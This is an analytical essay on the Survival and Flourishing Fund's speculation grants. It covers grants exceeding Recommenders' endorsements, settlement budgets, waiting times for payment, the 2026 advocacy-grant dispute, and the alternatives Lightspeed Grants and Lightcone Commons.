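Suppose an organisation's first dollar is worth 1 and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. A small round that stops funding at a value of 0.7 would recommend $120,000, and a larger one that stops at 0.4 would recommend $240,000. A speculation grant of $200,000 would exceed the first recommendation by $80,000 but fall within the second, even though the Recommenders had the same opinion of the organisation in both rounds. The Main Round of 2026 distributed $63.64 million and had a second Funder, so if speculation grants exceeded its recommendations by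 only a small amount, that would be weak evidence that they were well chosen.

### The Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab

The largest disagreement in either year was over this research group at the Australian National University. Speculators had given it $480,000, close to the average Speculator's budget, and the Recommenders endorsed $32,000. This case accounts for more than half of the 2024 excess.

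No group of Recommenders strongly favored the lab. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $4,000 from the Main Track, $8,000 from the Fairness Track and nothing from the Freedom Track. The remaining $20,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. So at least some Recommenders saw value in the lab, but none who strongly favored it had much money to direct.

The Recommenders may have thought $480,000 was far too much. They may also have given the application little attention. Any recommendation up to $480,000 would have left the lab with the same amount, so a Recommender with more than a hundred other applications to read had little reason to study this one closely. The recommended amount still mattered to whoever had approved the money, because the same opinions determined the settlement.

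The recommended amount, about 7% of the grant, does not show how much the Speculators got back, because their credit depends on the grant's first-dollar value. Suppose the Recommenders valued the lab's first dollar at 0.5, with the value falling in a straight line to zero at $500,000, and the round stopped funding at 0.468. It would then recommend $32,000. Suppose also that each unit of value earned $2.50 of credit. If SFF counted only the recommended dollars at settlement, the grant's first-dollar value would be about 15,500, and the Speculators would get back about $39,000. If it counted all $480,000 at the values the Recommenders gave, the total would be about 125,000, and the Speculators would get back about $312,000. SFF's published rules do not specify which method applies.

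The lab does not appear in the 2025 table. It may not have applied, or it may have applied and received no recommendation.

### The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute

In both 2024 and 2025, speculators gave this institute more than the Recommenders endorsed. It received $260,000 in 2024, when the Recommenders endorsed $53,000, and $235,000 in 2025, when they endorsed $85,000. Of the $495,000 total, the Recommenders endorsed $138,000. SFF does not carry an excess forward, so Tallinn paid the other $357,000.

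The institute's entire recommendation came from the Freedom Track in 2024 and from the Main Track in 2025. Two of the three Freedom Track Recommenders, Watson and Mowshowitz, served in both years, so a Speculator might have expected that track to back the institute again. The track's Recommenders may have changed their minds, or the Main Track's money may already have covered what they would have given.

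If one Speculator was behind all the money, that person probably knew about the first panel's verdict and went ahead anyway. SFF allows this, and the budget rule may not have made it very difficult. Suppose the Speculator started with $500,000, SFF counted only the recommended dollars, each of those dollars was worth 0.5, and each unit of value earned $2.50. After the 2024 settlement, the budget would be

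$500,000 − $260,000 + $66,250 = $306,250,

which was enough for another $235,000. After the 2025 settlement, it would be

$306,250 − $235,000 + $106,250 = $177,500.

If one Speculator made both grants, that person could have sent the institute almost half a million dollars against the advice of two panels before the rule left them unable to afford a third grant of that size. Different people may have made the two grants, in which case the second Speculator had not yet lost anything.

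### When a later panel disagreed with an earlier one

An organisation could do well in later rounds even if one panel had endorsed less than its speculation grant. The Topos Institute received $70,000 from Speculators in late 2023, but SFF's Recommenders endorsed only $4,000. They endorsed $213,000 in 2024 and $220,000 in 2025, both well above its speculation grants for those rounds.

Five of the seven organisations with an excess in late 2023 were also in the 2024 table: Topos, MATS, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The 2024 Recommenders endorsed more for each of them than Speculators had given that year. For all but MATS, the recommendation was also larger than the 2023 speculation grant.

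The seven organisations whose speculation grants exceeded their recommendations in 2024 did less well. Three of them were in the 2025 table. The Effective Institutions Project had a recommendation larger than its new speculation grant, but the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute and the Macrostrategy Research Initiative again had speculation grants larger than their recommendations.

Opinions also changed in the other direction. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety received a $50,000 speculation grant and a $1,146,000 recommendation. Speculators gave it more than eight times as much for the 2025 round, but its recommendation fell to $289,000.

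Some of these changes have ordinary explanations, such as a new project, a larger budget or other donors. But whoever gave Topos $70,000 in 2023 had to accept the opinion of Recommenders who valued Topos far less than later Recommenders did.

### Organisations missing from the tables

SFF's tables normally leave out the Speculators' least successful choices, the organisations that received a speculation grant and then no recommendation, so those grants aren't in the totals, the medians or the excess. The seven listed organisations account for all of the $0.85 million in excess grants that SFF reported in 2024.

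Many organisations probably got a speculation grant but no recommendation. Mowshowitz had "well over 100" charities with speculation grants to evaluate in 2024, but only 71 recipients in the table had one, which leaves at least 30 or so without a listed recommendation. A few of those may have been recommended, because SFF says it lists most of its final recommendations and may add others later.

A rougher estimate covers both years. If the two rounds evaluated more than 300 applications, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 95% figure suggests, more than 285 of them had speculation grants. Only 153 of those appear in the tables, so on these assumptions at most 54% of the applications that Speculators approved received a recommendation.

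If the minimum that Mowshowitz described applied in both years, the remaining 132 or more grants would each have been at least $10,000. They would add at least $1.32 million that the Recommenders did not endorse to the $1.44 million in the tables. The true excess for the two rounds would then be nearly double the published figure, or more if some of the missing grants were large.

A success rate of about half would not be bad for a Speculator, since many of the grants were small ones that got an organisation into the round. A large grant to an organisation that the Recommenders then rejected would be more serious, but the tables don't show whether there were any.

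### No public record for any Speculator

SFF doesn't name the Speculators and publishes only the combined total each organisation received, so even a complete list of grants would not show which Speculators chose well. For example, the table gives a single figure of $1.12 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024. That is more than twice the average Speculator's budget, so it probably came from several people.

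The tables also give only a rough idea of first-dollar values. If a speculation grant was smaller than the recommendation, the Recommenders presumably valued each of its dollars highly enough to meet the round's funding cut-off. But SFF does not publish the cut-off, which could be close to the value of the best dollar in the round or far below it. A $20,000 grant to an organisation that barely met the cut-off could look much the same in the tables as one to the Recommenders' favourite.

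The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not give the settlement budget in its description of the programme or in its results for 2024 and 2025. It also has not published any Speculator's budget before and after a settlement. Aaronson announced all nine of his grants in 2022, but he did so months before the Recommenders finished evaluating them.

### What the programme's growth suggests

The only public figures on how budgets changed cover the whole programme.

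| Date | Speculators | Combined budget | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About 20 | About $4 million | About $200,000 |
| December 2022 | About 20 | About $10 million | About $500,000 |
| February 2025 | About 40 | About $20 million | About $500,000 |

The first increase is surprisingly large, and the notice *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* does not say where the extra $6 million came from. Settlement alone seems an unlikely source. SFF's list for 2022 has $1.705 million in speculation grants. If SFF had settled them all by December, Tallinn would have needed to return that sum plus $6 million, about 4.5 times what the Speculators had spent. In SFF's hypothetical example, he returns less than twice the cost of Alice's grant. He may have been exceptionally generous, but more likely he also topped up the budgets directly. SFF's 2022 list may also be incomplete.

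Twenty new Speculators with $500,000 each would account for the whole second increase. If they started with the typical $400,000, they would account for $8 million of it, and the original group would have gained a combined $2 million in more than two years. Either way, Tallinn seems to have returned roughly what the Speculators spent, unless he withdrew money or some of the original group left.

Individual Speculators' budgets could change a lot even when the averages are stable, because Speculators share one settlement budget. The gap between the average and the typical budget suggests that a few Speculators have much larger budgets than the rest. They may have earned the money by choosing grants that the Recommenders liked, or Tallinn may have given them more to begin with.

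## Whether the grants shortened the wait for money

A speculation grant is meant to bring money sooner, but SFF's published lists contain amounts without payment dates, so nobody outside SFF can use them to compare how long applicants waited before 2022 and since. The remaining evidence is SFF's promises, a few people's accounts of delay, and the share of each round's money that SFF had already paid when it announced the results.

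### Who complained about delay

The most detailed complaints about delays come from Habryka, who has spent years making grants. When he launched a faster programme, Lightspeed Grants, in 2023, he wrote that existing grantmakers could take months to respond, often without sending any updates. A team whose first trial had gone well might then wait months before it could afford the next step. He blamed part of the delay on donors waiting to see whether another donor would pay first.

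In 2026, he told Chen that SFF's annual process was "really very slow and very heavy". He thought it was a bad experience for Funders too, because they get only one chance a year to decide where their money goes. But he said the annual schedule was "less bad than it sounds", since Speculators can give out a decent amount between rounds. According to SFF, his own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had $420,000 in speculation grants in 2024, which was 82% of the $513,500 that the round recommended for it.

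Chen, a recent applicant, said speculation grants arrive relatively quickly. But neither he nor Habryka gave the dates of a request and its payment or described an applicant's wait at SFF before 2022. Their accounts make it plausible that speculation grants are faster than the round, but don't show by how much.

### The requests of December 2022

*SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, a notice SFF published in December 2022, mentioned numerous recent emails from organisations that wanted expedited funding. The crypto exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had been a large funder of work on AI safety and other long-term risks, and many of its grantees suddenly lost money they were counting on.

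The timing makes it likely that some of the emails came from those grantees. Two days after the bankruptcy, the group Nonlinear announced emergency funding in a post that also links to *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, so at least one person saw SFF's programme as an answer to the same emergency. But SFF didn't mention FTX or say who had written or why they were short of money.

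SFF's own calendar could also explain some of the emails. The deadline for the second round of 2022 had passed in August, and a reader of the notice asked for even a very rough date for the next one, to help people short of funding decide whether to wait. An organisation that had missed the August deadline had good reason to ask about faster options, even if it had never received money from FTX.

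Speculation grants began about ten months before FTX went bankrupt, so the bankruptcy cannot be why the programme exists. At most, it gave more organisations a reason to use the grants.

### What SFF promises

SFF sets no deadline for a Speculator to decide. Its first announcement in 2022 said that money could arrive within a week of a request. It now says that most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and that most organisations receive the money within another month of approval. A successful applicant can therefore expect to wait up to about two months.

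The only well-documented decisions were faster than that. Aaronson announced his nine grants 15 days after asking his readers for suggestions, though that was the time to a decision, not to payment.

The main round has become slower since then. In 2022, it had two deadlines a year, with money due three or four months after each. An organisation that discovered a shortfall on a random day would have waited an average of three months for the next deadline, and six to seven months in total for the money. With one deadline a year, the average wait for the deadline is six months. On the 2026 calendar, the money takes another four to eight months, for a total of about ten to fourteen.

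If a speculation grant takes two months now, as it did in 2022, it saved the average applicant four or five months in 2022 and now saves about eight to twelve. The saving grew mostly because the alternative became slower.

These figures apply only to applicants who succeed. The others may hear nothing until the approval deadline has passed.

### Three applicants in 2026

Three imaginary organisations that each need $100,000 illustrate the difference. The first applies on 5 January 2026. A Speculator approves the full amount three weeks later, and SFF pays it by 26 February.

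The second organisation also applies on 5 January, but its Speculator approves only $10,000, enough to get it into the Main Round. SFF pays that by late February too. The Recommenders later endorse $100,000, and the other $90,000 arrives between September and the end of December, so the organisation waits eight to twelve months for most of its money.

The third applies on 23 April, one day late. A Speculator approves $10,000 in mid-May, and SFF pays it by mid-June. The Recommenders can't consider the application until the 2027 round. If that round has the same calendar and also results in a recommendation of $100,000, the other $90,000 will arrive between September and December 2027.

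| Applicant | Applied | First payment | Last payment | Wait for the full $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully funded by a Speculator | 5 January 2026 | $100,000 by 26 February 2026 | None | Less than two months |
| Mostly funded by the Main Round | 5 January 2026 | $10,000 by late February 2026 | $90,000 in September–December 2026 | Eight to twelve months |
| One day late | 23 April 2026 | $10,000 by mid-June 2026 | $90,000 in September–December 2027 | 16 to 20 months |

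A large speculation grant would help the late applicant most. If its Speculator had approved the full $100,000 in May, the applicant would have had all the money by mid-June 2026, more than a year before the next main round could pay.

A themed round could also shorten the wait. If the late applicant had a suitable project, it could enter the animal welfare round by 24 June 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to pay for recommendations in the themed rounds between November 2026 and the end of March 2027, 7 to 11 months after the organisation's late April application.

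SFF warns that its dates may change. The donor-advised fund's vetting could also delay payment, so a charity the fund has never paid before might not receive even a speculation grant within a month.

### How much of the money came early

By the time SFF announced the 2024 results, it had paid $4.84 million through speculation grants, or 24% of the $19.86 million it expected to distribute. At the same point in 2025, it had paid $6.74 million of $34.92 million, or 19%.

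| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected | $19.86 million | $34.92 million |
| Paid early and endorsed by the Recommenders | $3.99 million | $6.15 million |
| Paid early in excess of recommendations | $0.85 million | $0.59 million |
| Share of the total paid early | 24% | 19% |
| Matching pledges | None | $9.71 million |
| Share paid early, leaving out matching pledges | 24% | 27% |

The drop between the two years is mostly due to matching pledges, which account for $9.71 million of the 2025 total. Of the other $25.21 million, SFF had already paid 27%, slightly more than the year before.

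Some speculation grants in 2025 did not provide quick money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $880,000 in speculation grants that later became matching pledges, which an organisation could spend only after finding another donor. Another $50,000 had not yet been paid. Together, these sums are 12% of the speculation grants in the 2025 list.

The round would never have paid the money in excess of the recommendations, so the speculation grants didn't shorten the wait for it. Excluding this excess, the early money was 21% of what the Recommenders endorsed in 2024 and 18% in 2025.

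### What a typical recipient got early

The totals depend heavily on a few large grants. Among organisations that received a speculation grant, the median share of their total funding that came from that grant was 16% in 2024 and 24% in 2025, counting any matching pledge in the total. The 2025 figure slightly overstates how much money arrived early, because it includes speculation grants that SFF had awarded but not yet paid.

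About a quarter of the recipients with speculation grants received at least half of their total through them (18 of 71 in 2024 and 20 of 82 in 2025). One was the researcher John Wentworth, who had $200,000 in speculation grants and a recommendation of $258,000 in 2025. For an independent researcher, that could mean having most of a year's budget several months before the round finished.

But 23 recipients in 2024 and 18 in 2025 received less than a tenth of their total as a speculation grant. Longview Philanthropy received 2% of its total this way, which barely shortened its wait.

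How much sooner speculation grants arrived depends on when Speculators approved them, and SFF doesn't publish those dates. On the 2026 calendar, a grant approved on the last possible day, 6 May, should have been paid by about 6 June. Main Round money was due between September and December, so even the latest speculation grants should have arrived roughly three to seven months earlier.

If 24% of a round's money arrived three to seven months before the rest, the average dollar would arrive only about three to seven weeks sooner. That is a small gain for a programme whose purpose is speed. But the average is a poor guide to how much the grants helped, because early money matters far more to an organisation that would otherwise have to dismiss its staff than to one with two years of savings. To judge the programme, SFF would need to know how many of the early dollars went to organisations that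 could not have waited without dismissing staff.

### The advocacy grants of 2026

In 2026, SFF may have removed this advantage for roughly 25 advocacy organisations when it blocked their speculation grants partway through the round. Habryka told Chen that all of them had been relying on the money.

Habryka first guessed that the sum was $5 million to $6 million, then said it might be only $3 million, and finally settled on a range of $3 million to $10 million. He knew of one $500,000 grant and mentioned a few others without giving amounts. As a Speculator, he was in a good position to hear about such grants, but he also had a reason to present SFF's decision in a bad light. He said the decision had "pushed me over the edge" on building an alternative.

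His guess of $5 million to $6 million is large compared with earlier years. It equals about two-thirds to four-fifths of all the speculation money in the 2025 list, and would average $200,000 to $240,000 for each of the 25 organisations, at least five times the 2025 median. But some AI policy groups received that much or more in 2025, including the Secure AI Project, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which received $285,000. The Main Round also nearly doubled in size between 2025 and 2026, so the guess could be about right if Speculators became more generous too.

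What happened to the money is less clear. Habryka first described the grants as "blocked" and later as "delayed". If SFF refused the grants, the organisations could get money only if the Recommenders later endorsed them, but they might have received the same sums in the autumn if SFF only postponed payment.

The published transcript isn't reliable enough to settle a distinction between two verbs, because an AI system edited it. Chen warns that the edits sometimes distort what a speaker meant, and he advises readers to listen to the audio when the exact wording matters. The passage about speculation grants contains visible mistakes. In one sentence, Habryka appears to say that the programme frees "grantors" from relying on the slow round, when he must have meant grantees.

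Chen didn't dispute the story, but he added no evidence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't mention the decision in its general information for the 2026 round. It does invite applications for policy advocacy in the climate round and for legislative advocacy in the animal welfare round, so it had no general objection to funding advocacy. This fits Habryka's claim that the decision concerned speculation grants in particular. Habryka didn't name the 25 organisations, so readers can't check the year's recommendations to see whether they eventually got their money.

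If SFC's panel of outside organisations reviewed some of the advocacy grants, SFF may have wanted a second opinion on work that could backfire politically before releasing the money. That would be a reasonable precaution, but it would delay payment.

A late refusal can also do more harm than an early one. Suppose an organisation that spends $50,000 a month expects a $200,000 speculation grant in June. It may turn down another donor or hire someone in May. If the money comes in November instead, it has to find $250,000 elsewhere to cover the five months. Speculators can promise quick funding only if SFF tells them early which grants it will not allow.

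### Lightspeed Grants

Habryka's first attempt at a faster system was Lightspeed Grants in 2023. His team at Lightcone Infrastructure ran it with about five evaluators and software based on the S-Process. Applications closed on 6 July, a month after opening, and the form was supposed to take one or two hours. Individuals could apply without a fiscal sponsor. Lightspeed promised to answer within 60 days, or within 14 days for applicants who asked for a quick grant and explained the urgency.

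The 14-day option was closely related to SFF's programme because speculators could spend their SFF budgets on Lightspeed applicants before the round finished. Lightspeed had shortened the application and sped up the round, but its most urgent cases still depended on individuals who could approve a grant alone.

Lightspeed opened with a budget of $5 million and recommended $9.62 million, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund included in its $21.29 million total for the second round of 2023. A process with a 60-day target could evidently handle a sum close to what SFF's own Recommenders endorsed in that round, but the total doesn't show how many applicants heard back in time.

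Making grants quickly took a lot of the organisers' money and time. Lightspeed paid five evaluators $20,000 each, and Habryka estimated that the round also used about eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He later said he wanted to revive the programme but wasn't sure how sustainable the work would be. He also mentioned that FTX had sued Lightcone, which made it harder to run a programme that distributed millions of dollars. FTX's collapse had probably increased the demand for fast grants in 2022.

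### The quarterly plan

When Habryka spoke to Chen in 2026, he was planning a new platform with a funding round every three months. He hoped to open it to the public in mid-July and distribute about $10 million in August. The plan went ahead a little later as Lightcone Commons. According to *Lightcone Commons*, applications for the first round closed on 23 August, recommendations were due by 23 October, and Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million.

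Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders gave the same amount. The others on Habryka's tentative list, including Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, had offered a total of about $14.3 million, enough to meet the condition even if one of the smaller funders dropped out. The first round has since finished, and Lightcone Commons has published a report on what it funded.

Mowshowitz, who joined the first round as an evaluator and has taken part in SFF four times, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the platform is meant to complement SFF. Still, an applicant who needs money quickly can easily compare the two.

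| Route | Decision | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SFF speculation grant | Usually within a few weeks to a month | Usually within a month of approval |
| SFF Main Round of 2026 | About five months after the deadline | September to December |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Within 60 days, or 14 days for quick grants | No date promised |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Two months after the deadline | About a month after the decision |
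| Lightcone Commons, direct grant | A goal of one to two weeks for decision and payment together | Included in the goal |

The difference is greatest for applicants who miss a deadline. Someone who applied to Lightcone Commons on 24 August 2026, a day late, could expect an answer by about 23 January 2027 and money about a month later, six months after applying. The late SFF applicant in the earlier example would wait 16 to 20 months for money from the Main Round.

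Even so, one reader commented that taking two to five months to decide was slower than other major grantmakers and much slower than start-up investors. Habryka replied that he had closed applications early only because a fixed pool made the first round easier to run. He expected later rounds to average about two months, and he hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, with decisions in two to three weeks.

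Lightcone Commons has its own version of speculation grants, called direct grants. By default, the people who make them can see every application, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. Habryka planned a limited number of direct grants for the first round, but in later rounds he wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. He also expected to let SFF's Speculators use some of their existing budgets on the platform.

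Each funder can review a direct grant personally before the money goes out, have Lightcone's staff run through a simple checklist, or have the money sent as soon as possible. Lightcone can refuse to handle a grant through its own charity or company, but the funder can then pay the organisation directly. A dispute like the one over advocacy grants would therefore be less likely to stop the money, although a funder who chose the fastest option would give up the chance to catch a harmful grant.

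Applicants no longer need a quick grant to enter the round, so an evaluator can consider a project that no direct grantor has noticed. Separating entry to the round from quick funding, which SFF has combined since 2024, also lets a direct grantor reserve the whole budget for people who need money soon.

If Habryka manages monthly rounds with decisions in two to three weeks, even direct grants will save most applicants only a week or two. SFF's Speculators can save an applicant most of a year, largely because SFF holds its main round so rarely.
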